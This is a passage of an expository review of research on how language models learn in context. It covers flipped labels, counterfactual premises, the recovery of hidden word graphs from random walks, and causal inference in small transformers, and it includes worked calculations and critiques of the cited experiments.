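Recency bias is an order effect in which later examples count for more. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, tested for it on 69 problems where at least one example had the same answer as the question. It compared prompts that put such an example last with prompts that put it earlier, and found a recency bias. A model could show this bias because it gives extra weight to recent evidence or because it sometimes copies the most recent answer. A better test of updating would use a late example that changes the rule without containing the answer.

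### Flipped labels

Flipped labels come close to a decisive example in ordinary language. If the labels are reliable and can have only their usual meanings or the opposite ones, one clearly favourable review labelled "negative" shows that the meanings are reversed.

Small language models need much more than one example. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, with detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B. This model classified 90.4% of SST-2 film reviews correctly with no examples. After eight examples with flipped labels, 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels and 47.4% the usual ones. A single flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5–10 points on sentiment tasks.

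This is far slower than a Bayesian learner would be if it expected most labels to be right. Suppose the flipped meaning starts at odds of 1 to 999 and the learner expects 5% of labels to be wrong. The flipped meaning then has a probability of 27% after two examples and 87% after three. For the odds to be only even after eight examples, each example would have to multiply them by about 2.4, which is what would happen if the learner expected about 30% of labels to be wrong. A much lower prior would also explain the delay. And since the model's results are averages, it may have flipped completely in some prompts and not at all in others.

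Krishna Kumar goes too far in concluding that few-shot prompts can't override the meanings of labels in models of this size. The main supporting measure counts answers that match both the correct label and the flipped one. No answer can match both when they differ, so the measure would be zero for any model. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative, so a model that kept to the usual meanings was, in a sense, following that instruction.

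Other results are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers, state-space models (a newer kind of recurrent network) and hybrids of the two all learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Models with self-attention gained the most from additional examples. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone failed severely when the examples swapped "yes" and "no" on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Finetuning the model on prompts that contained examples worked much better. A model relies on the usual meanings of "yes" and "no" in nearly every text, so it may need more evidence to reverse them than to reverse the labels of a classification task.

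### A premise that contradicts stored knowledge

A prompt can also settle a matter by stipulating a premise. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while retrieving the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

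They identify two ways a model can fail. It may ignore the context and answer "France", or it may follow the context too far and answer "Canada" when the premise is that New York is in Canada, which is irrelevant to the Eiffel Tower's location.

They tested large models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where guessing scores 50% on average. Each premise repeated something the model knew, added a new link (too much rain makes Timmy eat vegetables), contradicted a known link (too much rain makes deserts expand), or was irrelevant. They tested GPT-4o with direct answers, with written reasoning, and after finetuning on 160 worked examples. They also tested GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, which reasons before it answers.

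| Premise | GPT-4o and GPT-5 without finetuning | GPT-4o after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known facts | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds a link | 60–75% | about 90% |
| Contradicts a link | close to 50% | slightly higher |
| Irrelevant | high, with GPT-5 near 100% | higher than before finetuning |

In the contradictory cases, answers sometimes followed stored facts and sometimes followed the premise. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy makes models less likely to accept false premises. Some of the questions also have debatable answers. For example, one premise is that too much rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether too much rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is yes, because larger deserts would have more cacti, but someone who knows that cacti rot in wet soil could reasonably say no. A score near 50% may therefore exaggerate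 the failure.

Their experiments with small transformers are less ambiguous. They trained these on made-up facts until the models could combine two facts to answer new questions, then finetuned them on questions with a counterfactual premise. The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This gives the right answer for Paris and Italy, but the wrong answer when the premise is irrelevant. Accuracy on irrelevant premises stayed low, even though they made up a third of the finetuning data.

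When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type. A transformer can learn to let one statement override a stored fact and leave the rest alone, but, as with teaching sequences, it needs the right training.

The difficulty with contradictions appears in more than one set of questions. In *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?*, Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six datasets, including 1,800 new problems in nine logical forms. The models consistently reasoned worse when the premises conflicted with what they had learned in training.

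### A single forward pass and written reasoning

In a single forward pass, a model has to track the surviving hypotheses in its activations with a fixed number of layers. When it writes out its reasoning, it can write "not the second bit" and read those words in every later pass. The text then lists the eliminated hypotheses, and the number of steps no longer depends on the number of layers.

This should help with problems like parity. A standard method, Gaussian elimination, finds the relevant bits through a sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that this is poorly suited to a transformer's parallel computation. Current language models also write long mathematical proofs that software checks line by line, so they can take discrete logical steps in extended reasoning, whether or not they can do so within a single pass.

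Being able to take such steps doesn't guarantee that a model will start from the right premises. In the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, written reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o when a premise contradicted stored knowledge, and GPT-5 also scored near 50%. The comparison within GPT-4o better isolates the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The result is still informative because the questions needed only a couple of logical steps, so the difficulty probably lay in deciding whether to accept the premise, which writing more steps doesn't settle.

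Adding reasoning to the examples does not reliably help either. Upasani and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B worked solutions instead of bare answers as examples for graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose with up to four examples, then levelled off and declined. De Wynter's step-by-step prompts were also especially sensitive to differences between the test inputs and the examples.

### Telling elimination from fast gradual updating

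None of these experiments cleanly separates elimination from fast but gradual updating. A sudden change in the answer doesn't establish elimination, because steadily growing evidence can produce one too. A better experiment would vary the model's initial odds on a wrong hypothesis, present one example that rules it out, and record the odds before and after.

Suppose the example carries a fixed amount of evidence and divides the wrong hypothesis's odds by 19. A hypothesis that had higher odds before the example will then still have higher odds after it. If the example instead eliminates the hypothesis, the odds fall to the same low level wherever they started. That level is 0.01 in this illustration because a network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero.

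| Odds of the wrong hypothesis before | After fixed evidence | After elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.53 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 53 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

On a graph of log odds after the example against log odds before it, fixed evidence gives a line of slope 1 and elimination gives a flat line. An experimenter who tested only the first row might see the preferred answer change in both cases and miss this difference.

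The steering experiments by Bigelow and colleagues come close to this test. The effects of steering and examples added up in log odds, which corresponds to a slope of 1 and favours gradual accumulation. But a steering vector may also affect the answer directly after the model has processed the examples, which would produce the same slope. Changing the starting odds through training, by making some functions more common than others, would be safer. Lin and colleagues' setup would suit this well because it lists the candidates and the experimenter knows exactly which examples are decisive.

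The test would need two controls. The query should not resemble the decisive example, so that copying its label can't help. A second set of prompts should replace the decisive example with one that has the same label but rules out no hypotheses, to show how much any additional example changes the odds. Even then, a flat line wouldn't prove that the model keeps a list of hypotheses. Exact least squares would also produce a flat line, because the learner's starting point no longer matters once the examples determine the weights.

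## Whether models recover the hidden graph behind a sequence

Researchers have given language models random walks over hidden graphs to test whether the models can recover a structure by combining many pieces of evidence. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links, called edges, between some of them. A single step of a walk doesn't reveal the whole graph, whereas one example can be enough to show which of three bits decides a label.

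The models come to represent the graph in their activations, but researchers disagree about whether they need that representation, because copying earlier pairs of words also gives correct predictions. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" if researchers can read it from the activations but the model doesn't use it. A "flexibly deployable" representation also works in contexts other than the one that produced it.

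### Random walks over a grid of words

The dispute began with Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4×4 grid and generated a walk that always moved to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. The prompt contained only the words visited, and Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next one. A smaller grid shows how this works:

| Left | Middle | Right |
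|---|---|---|
| apple | bird | milk |
| sand | sun | plane |
| opera | box | car |

A walk might begin "apple bird sun plane milk bird". The next word can be "apple", "milk" or "sun". Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then sharply once the context was long enough.

This measure can't show whether the model has inferred the grid. "Sun" followed "bird" earlier in the walk, so a model that only copied earlier transitions would predict "sun" and get the maximum score, and one that had inferred all three neighbours would score no higher.

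Park and colleagues therefore looked at the activations. For each word, they averaged the vectors from its recent occurrences. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the words along the first two. With enough context, the plot for a late layer looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. They found similar maps for rings and hexagonal grids, and in other Llama and Gemma models.

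The result was less clear with familiar words. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But the model learned to predict valid neighbours on the new ring, so evidently the new structure doesn't have to dominate the representation for the predictions to be right.

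### Measuring the map with Dirichlet energy

To quantify how well the activations match a graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice. Energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors.

If four words lie on a line and each has a single number instead of a vector, the energy is the sum of the squared differences along the edges, with each edge counted twice. When the numbers along the line are 1, 2, 3 and 4, each squared difference is 1 and the energy is 6. When they are 1, 3, 2 and 4, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 4, and the energy is 18. Giving every word the same number would bring the energy to zero, but the map would be useless. Park and colleagues ruled this out because the words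 stayed distinct in their plots and the energy never reached zero.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions, and they suggest that it implicitly minimises the energy. They also proved that if a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy without collapsing, its first two principal components are the coordinates that mathematicians often use to draw the graph, which would explain why the plots look like grids. Energy minimisation would also fit the view that a forward pass gradually optimises something, although here it would be optimising a map instead of a regression rule.

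The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because an induction circuit also has to record which word preceded which before it can copy. A trace of the graph could therefore appear first even if the model were only copying.

### The argument against simple memorisation

Park and colleagues considered the possibility that the model was copying, and compared its accuracy with that of an ideal memoriser. The memoriser always predicts a valid neighbour if the current word has appeared before, and never does so otherwise. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in l steps is

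1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

Park and colleagues compared Llama with two simple memorisers on a grid of 25 words. A memoriser that needs to see a word once would score 64% after 25 steps and 98% after 100, while one that needs to see it twice would score 26% and 91%. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. It rose slowly at first and then faster, and they conclude that memorisation can't explain its performance.

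This rules out only copiers that work perfectly after seeing a pair once or twice. In a real model, an induction circuit competes with other predictions learned from ordinary text, where lists of unrelated nouns rarely repeat the same pairs for long. A copier that became confident only after many repeats would also improve slowly at first and then quickly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, which reuses the grid task to compare model designs, uses a similar baseline more cautiously, to mark when copying becomes possible rather than to set an upper limit on graph learning.

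Park and colleagues also found that the fast phase began later on larger grids, roughly following a power law. They compare this to percolation, in which adding edges one by one between nodes suddenly joins most of them into one connected piece, though they call the analogy loose. A model that only copied from its prompt would also need more context on a larger grid, because each word appears less often.

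### Arditi's reply

Arditi (2026) tested the copying explanation directly in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the ICLR conference's blog track. Every pair of adjacent words in a walk is connected by an edge in the graph, so an induction circuit that repeats earlier pairs will always make valid predictions.

Arditi reproduced the grid result in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. To find the relevant heads, he gave the model random sequences that repeated once, then ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the previous token or to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. He then ablated the top heads of each kind during the grid task.

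| Heads removed | Accuracy on the grid task | Grid visible in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

The model relies on these heads for the task. Without the top 32 induction heads, the map remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so encoding the graph isn't enough for good predictions. Accuracy kept rising with context after this ablation, so either the remaining heads can still copy or something else contributes. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy levelled off as context grew.

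Arditi argues that the map is a by-product of the previous-token heads. These heads mix the previous word into each word's vector, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. A word's vector, averaged over many occurrences, therefore contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours.

He showed that averaging over neighbours is enough to produce a grid. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 entries, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors to it. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear 4×4 grid after it.

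An example with four words on a line, a–b–c–d, shows why. Their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so every pair starts with a squared distance of 2. After one round of mixing, the first word's vector is a + b, the second's is b + (a + c)/2, and so on. The squared distances from the first word to the other three are now 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which matches their order on the line, even though no step in the calculation searches for a line or represents one as a whole.

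Individual activations also fit the account. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its vector tended to lie between the average vector for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

Arditi acknowledges several limits. A real attention head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and a real model has many heads and layers, while the toy model has only one step. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so the toy model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. He also studied only the 4×4 grid, where copying pairs is enough to succeed, so his results may not apply to tasks that require more.

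### Why the grid takes time to appear

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), two of whom worked on the original study, offer a possible answer to the timing problem in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They analysed a simplified transformer in which some attention goes from each word to earlier occurrences of its neighbours. As the context grows, the averages from this attention become less noisy. Each layer repeats the averaging, which removes sharp differences between neighbours faster than gradual changes across the graph.

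Suppose each round replaces the value of every word on the four-word line with the midpoint between that value and the average of the neighbouring words' values. After one round, the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 0 everywhere. The gradual pattern 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 becomes 0.75, 0.375, −0.375, −0.75, which has the same shape at three quarters of the size. After several rounds, mostly gradual patterns remain, and these place the words in order.

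On this account, the averaging causes energy to fall and isn't driven by that fall. Yang and colleagues support this with measurements from Llama-3.1-8B, where total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the most gradual patterns rose. Energy minimisation alone would not explain why the model preserves those patterns.

Their theory assumes the attention patterns without explaining how they arise, although the assumed patterns cover more than 70% of the attention connections in the real model. It also fits imperfectly with Arditi's ablations. The theory relies on attention to earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, which induction heads provide, yet the map survived the removal of the top 32 induction heads. Other heads may do enough of the averaging, but nobody seems to have tested this.

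Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would tolerate errors in the walk. When they replaced 1% of steps with jumps to random words, Llama's predictions eventually contained no invalid steps. This is good evidence that the model is robust to errors, but not that it has a map of the graph, because a model that just copied whichever word had most often followed the current one would also ignore such rare errors.

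### Whether the model uses the map

A map that begins as a by-product can still affect the model's predictions, and Park and colleagues had run a preliminary test of this. They changed the last word's activation so that its coordinates along the first two principal components matched those of a different word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%.

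These coordinates therefore influence predictions. But they also help identify the word, so changing them might just make the induction heads look up a different word's successors. Park and colleagues describe their method as rudimentary.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the grid result and found similar maps for several new graphs. To test whether the model uses these maps, he identified three directions that captured most of the map for one fixed arrangement of words and removed them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

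Ransome also ablated 32 of what he calls "copy heads", which reduced accuracy to 28%. Deleting the map as well reduced it to 20%. He gives chance as 18.8%, because the average word has three neighbours out of 16. A random walk visits well-connected words more often, which raises chance to 19.8%, so removing both seems to have left the model almost no better than chance.

Ransome concludes from these results that the map is part of how the copy heads contribute to performance. He slightly misdescribes Arditi's findings by attributing the loss of the map to removing induction heads. In Arditi's experiment, removing the previous-token heads disrupted the map, and Ransome's accuracy figures closely match those for that ablation.

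The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their framing suggests. If previous-token heads write information about neighbours into each word's vector, and later heads use that information to copy, then deleting the map will damage copying. In that case, the model uses the information but doesn't have to treat it as a map. Ransome also found that the map occupied quite different directions when the same words had different positions on the grid. As he notes, neighbour mixing predicts this, since each word's vector then includes information about different neighbours.

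### Two graphs in one prompt

If a prompt mixed two graphs, a model that only tallied transitions might blend them into one map. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief or Circuitry?* by giving Llama-3.1-8B prompts made of 100-token segments, each from a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a 16-word ring. In one version, both graphs used the same words. They report that with an even mixture, the activations encoded the grid and the ring at once, in separate sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

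The result suggests that both graphs are encoded, but it is weak evidence against copying. Principal components are at right angles by construction, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave the comparison of these subspaces with the graphs' own coordinates to future work. Applying Arditi's neighbour mixing to both graphs at once would show whether a blend can also look like two maps. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' numerical measure, normalised Dirichlet energy, should fall as structure emerges, but it rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, a small change compared with the spread in the results.

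They also fitted the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues to the accuracy curves. In the fit, the grid began with lower odds than the ring. They attribute this to a bias against complex structures, since the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, but with only two graphs, any other difference between them would explain the gap equally well. Accuracy on the grid also rose later when more of the prompt came from the ring. A copier would show the same delay because it would have fewer grid transitions to copy.

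Their interventions are more informative. In activation patching, they ran the model on a prompt from one graph (the donor) and copied its activation at the last word into a run on a prompt from the other graph (the recipient) that ended on the same word. They then took the model's average raw score for that word's neighbours in the donor's graph and subtracted the average for its neighbours in the recipient's graph.

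| Layer patched (of 32) | Share of the donor's preference recovered | Contrast for edges missing from the recipient's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

Patching the late layers made the model favour edges that had never occurred in the recipient's prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than replay transitions, but the donor's prompt could have contained those edges. A 1,400-token walk crosses each edge of a 4×4 grid about 58 times on average, so copying could have produced the donor's prediction. By layer 30, that prediction is nearly complete, and patching mostly transfers it to the recipient.

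Steering avoids part of this problem because it doesn't copy one prompt's answer into another. The researchers derived a grid-minus-ring vector from 1,000 prompts of each kind and added it to the activations on new ring prompts. At the highest strength, this recovered 0.449 of the contrast between grid and ring predictions. Subtracting the vector moved predictions the other way, while random vectors and vectors derived from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

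Llama therefore seems to have a general signal for "grid rather than ring" that influences its predictions. The signal doesn't contain the whole graph, since steering had much less effect on edges absent from the prompt. If the words kept their places across prompts, part of the effect could come from word frequencies, because the grid's four inner words make up a third of a grid walk but only a quarter of a ring walk.

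Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that structure inference and induction circuits operate in parallel. This is plausible, but the evidence for induction circuits is considerably stronger than the evidence for structure inference.

### Transitions the model has never seen

The clearest way to tell whether a model has learned a map or only a record of transitions is to test it on a transition that the structure allows but the prompt never contained. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma-2-27B. The prompt followed a walk on a hidden 4×4 grid. Each node had four words, and each visit showed one of them at random. The researchers withheld certain word-to-word transitions between neighbouring nodes, then tested whether the model favoured them.

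After a long context, the model gave higher scores to neighbours than to non-neighbours, even on the withheld transitions. The gap was 2.2 standard deviations larger than after a short context, though 0.78 smaller than for ordinary transitions. A model that only copied exact word pairs would not be expected to favour the withheld words.

However, the four words on a node had similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods. If food words had often followed animal words, a model that copied by category could have predicted a new pairing of an animal and a food. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found may be able to do something like this. A stricter test would put unrelated words on each node. An even stricter one would withhold every transition between two neighbouring nodes, so that a model could infer the missing edge only from the regular shape of the grid.

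In a simpler experiment with a 6×6 grid and one word per node, Hosseini and colleagues inserted the test sequence once near the start of the prompt. This barely changed the predictions, which they take as evidence that the model wasn't relying only on copying. But they had excluded only longer stretches of the test sequence from the rest of the prompt, so its pairs of consecutive words could still occur there. A walk of 1,024 tokens contains each possible step eight or nine times on average, so one more occurrence would make little difference to a model that copies earlier pairs.

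Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight the activations' path is from one token to the next. In the grid tasks, the path became straighter with more context, and predictions improved as it did. In few-shot tasks such as naming capitals, the path through the answers did not consistently straighten. They conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of prompt, so even a firm result about graph tracing might not apply to question-and-answer examples.

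### Using the map for another task

A model that has learned a map should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this with four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and lines of words. For lines, the prompt listed random pairs of adjacent words instead of a walk.

The first experiment made a small change to where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model had to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models did well in the first condition and struggled in the second, even though their activations encoded the graph equally well in both.

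This is what one would expect if the model relied mainly on induction circuits. When the model continues a walk directly, the current token is the last word visited, so an induction head can match it immediately. In a reply to a user, formatting tokens come after that word, so the model first has to work out which word to look up. The model still has the map in this case, but the map helps little.

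The main test was called adaptive world modelling. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule that maps one position to another, such as "two steps down". In the small grid above, the prompt might pair "apple" with "opera" and "bird" with "box", then give "milk" for the model to complete. The model can't get the correct answer, "car", by copying, because "milk" and "car" are never adjacent in the walk.

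The open models did poorly, with their best results on grids at about 40%, for rules of one or two steps on the 4×4 grid. For the one-step rule, guessing a word that had appeared next to the query would score 33%. For the two-step rule, picking at random from the words not used in the examples would also score 33%. Only eight words on a 4×4 grid have another word two steps below them, and the prompt used six of these pairs as examples, which leaves three unused words besides the query.

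Accuracy was usually much higher when Lepori and colleagues listed every word with its coordinates, above 75% for some models, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. Activations for words in the examples encoded the graph less faithfully than activations for the same words in the walk, which suggests that the models had partly lost the graph's structure by the time they needed it. Neither longer walks nor examples of the whole task helped.

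Reasoning models could in principle avoid this problem by writing the map down. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with about 1,500 tokens of a walk or 1,500 word pairs. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Most of the models also predicted valid next words on grids, so they could extract local transitions but rarely assembled them into a usable map.

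Part of the gap between lines and grids may come from the format, since a list of pairs shows the edges more plainly than a walk does. A grid is also harder to reconstruct because the model has to fit the words together in two dimensions and then infer from the examples which direction counts as down. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy, but they still made mistakes.

Newer reasoning models have replaced these, and nobody seems to have rerun the test on them, so the collapse on grids may well be out of date. Any rerun should record whether the model can run code, because a short program can list the pairs in a walk and rebuild the grid from them, whatever the model's activations encode.

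## Whether models infer causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph holds more information than a map of a word grid, which shows only which words can follow which. The graph's edges are arrows, and their direction determines what happens when someone changes one of the variables.

Small transformers can be trained to infer which earlier token a later one depends on, and to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals in simple artificial systems. Large language models often answer causal questions from familiar associations, even when the prompt contains all the information needed. These findings are compatible, partly because the artificial tasks leave out much of what makes causal inference hard.

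### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose a hospital gives a drug only to its severely ill patients, who make up half of the total, and each patient's recovery score is

score = 10 + 2 × drug − 5 × severity,

where drug and severity are each 0 or 1. The hospital records the drug and the score but not the severity. Its untreated patients, who are all mildly ill, score 10, and its treated patients, who are all severely ill, score 7. Each rung then gives a different score for going without the drug:

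| Rung | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What do patients without the drug score? | 10 |
| Intervention | What would the average score be if nobody got the drug? | 7.5 |
| Counterfactual | What would a treated patient who scored 7 have scored without the drug? | 5 |

The drug looks harmful from association alone. An intervention, written do(drug = 0), breaks the link between severity and treatment, so the average includes both mild patients, who score 10, and severe patients, who score 5. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) describes three steps for computing a counterfactual. The first, abduction, is to infer the unrecorded facts of the case, so a score of 7 with the drug implies a severity of 1. The second is to set the drug to 0, and the third is to recalculate the score, which is 10 − 5 = 5.

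The hospital's records alone can't answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. If severity had no effect and the drug lowered the score by 3, the records would be identical, but withholding the drug from everyone would give an average score of 10. Telling these systems apart requires an intervention or outside knowledge.

### A dependency graph stored in the weights

Theoretical work on transformers uses "causal structure" to mean dependencies between tokens, which belong on the lowest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, association. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. For example, the fourth token might depend on the second, and the fifth on the third. Every training sequence has the same graph of parents but new transition probabilities,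 which give the chance of each token for a given parent. A model can therefore store the graph in its weights but has to estimate the probabilities from the prompt.

Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer produces this division. The first attention layer learns to attend from each position to its parent. The second layer finds earlier positions whose parent matches the current token and averages the tokens at those positions. If every token's parent is the token just before it, the result is an induction circuit, whose previous-token head is the simplest case of a stored dependency graph.

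In the proof, the gradient at the start of training pushes each position to attend most to the position that is most informative about it. That position is the parent, because each further step along a chain loses information. If each token is a bit that matches its parent 80% of the time, it matches its grandparent only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. In experiments, trained transformers recovered a variety of graphs. With several heads, they also handled tokens with more than one parent.

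### Inferring each token's parent from the prompt

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed the arrangement by keeping the transition probabilities fixed throughout training and changing the graph from prompt to prompt. Each prompt contains several example sequences from one graph, followed by a new sequence to predict.

The ideal method is Bayesian model averaging over the candidate parents. All earlier positions are equally likely at the outset, so the posterior for position j being the parent of position h is

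P(j | examples) = Πₗ π(xₕˡ | xⱼˡ) / Σₖ Πₗ π(xₕˡ | xₖˡ).

Here xₕˡ is the token at position h in example l, and π(a | b) is the probability of token a when its parent is b. Π multiplies over the examples, and Σ adds over all candidates k.

Suppose the tokens are bits and a child copies its parent with probability 0.8. In five examples, the child matches candidate A four times and candidate B twice. The likelihood is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192 for A and 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.00512 for B, so with equal priors the posterior odds are 16 to 1 for A. If these are the only candidates, A is the parent with 94% probability. When A is 1 and B is 0 in the new sequence, model averaging gives the child a 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 76% chance of being 1. A learner that committed to A would give it an 80% chance.

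Attention is well suited to this calculation. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms and then exponentiating, and a softmax exponentiates scores and divides by their total. If a head's score for each candidate is the sum of log π over the examples, its attention shares are exactly the posterior probabilities. In the construction by Wei and colleagues, each first-layer head retrieves the token at the same position in one of the examples, and the second layer compares the tokens retrieved for the child with those retrieved for each candidate.

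Two-layer transformers trained on the task chose parents with slightly more error than the ideal method. Their second-layer attention settled on the true parents, and the weights that set the scores matched log π, apart from constants that the softmax cancels. Standard transformers with MLPs performed about as well. A match in the weights is much stronger evidence for a Bayesian procedure than a match in the answers. Here the procedure consists of copying tokens and comparing the copies, so the Bayesian and copying accounts describe the same computation.

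However, the match depends on the kind of data. When the tokens were vectors of continuous numbers, the exact posterior required squared terms that this type of layer can't represent. The trained model performed noticeably worse than the ideal when it had few examples.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that, across 45 small two-layer models, predictions involving hidden common causes respected screening off, meaning that once the common cause is known, one of its effects carries no further information about another. This result also concerns dependencies, the lowest rung of the causal ladder.

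### What the parent leaves open

A model can identify which token is the parent without being able to predict what an intervention would do. Suppose two bits, A and B, agree 80% of the time, and each equals 1 half the time. The possible pairs have the same probabilities whether A causes B or B causes A, so observing more pairs never changes a Bayesian learner's odds between the two hypotheses, however long the prompt.

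The hypotheses make different predictions once someone intervenes. If A causes B, observing that B is 1 raises the probability that A is 1 to 80%, but setting B to 1 leaves it at 50%. Interventions also provide evidence about which hypothesis is true, which observations do not. Suppose an experimenter sets A ten times and B matches it eight times. If A causes B, each match has probability 0.8 and each mismatch 0.2, whereas if B causes A, both have probability 0.5. Even prior odds therefore become 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9 to 1 in favour of A causing B.

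The transformers that Wei and colleagues trained never had to make this distinction. A parent always came before its child, which revealed the direction of every arrow in the graph, and the models were never asked what would happen if someone intervened to set a token. A model could score perfectly by using the graph only to choose which tokens to attend to.

### Counterfactuals about systems learned in training

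Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether a transformer can learn about interventions and counterfactuals by predicting text. The text describes systems of four variables in a small artificial language. Each variable equals a constant plus a combination of the variables before it, with a little noise. The four constants and six possible links can each be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems.

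The training text had two kinds of string. Data strings identified a system by a four-letter code and listed interventions on up to two of its variables, along with the resulting values. Inference strings identified a system, stated some observations and interventions, and gave the correct counterfactual answers. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included only data strings.

It could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems. Its average error in predicting a variable's mean was 0.016, against 0.017 for the other systems and about 2.2 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The model can't have memorised these answers, so it must have learned each system from its data strings and applied an inference procedure learned from other systems.

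Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the systems in the model's activations. From about the fifth of the model's 12 layers, a simple probe could read many of the constants and links better than chance, though some only weakly. In one example, they altered the activations until the probe read a missing link as present, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered system. This suggests that the model uses the information the probe reads, but a single example is weak evidence for a general claim.

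Pearl argued that networks trained to predict passively observed data can't get beyond association. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that passive data can still describe interventions, as when Alice decides to eat a cake in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to see whether it makes her grow. This is a good reply to the claim about prediction. But because their training text included interventions and worked counterfactuals, it doesn't address the more basic point that observations alone don't determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

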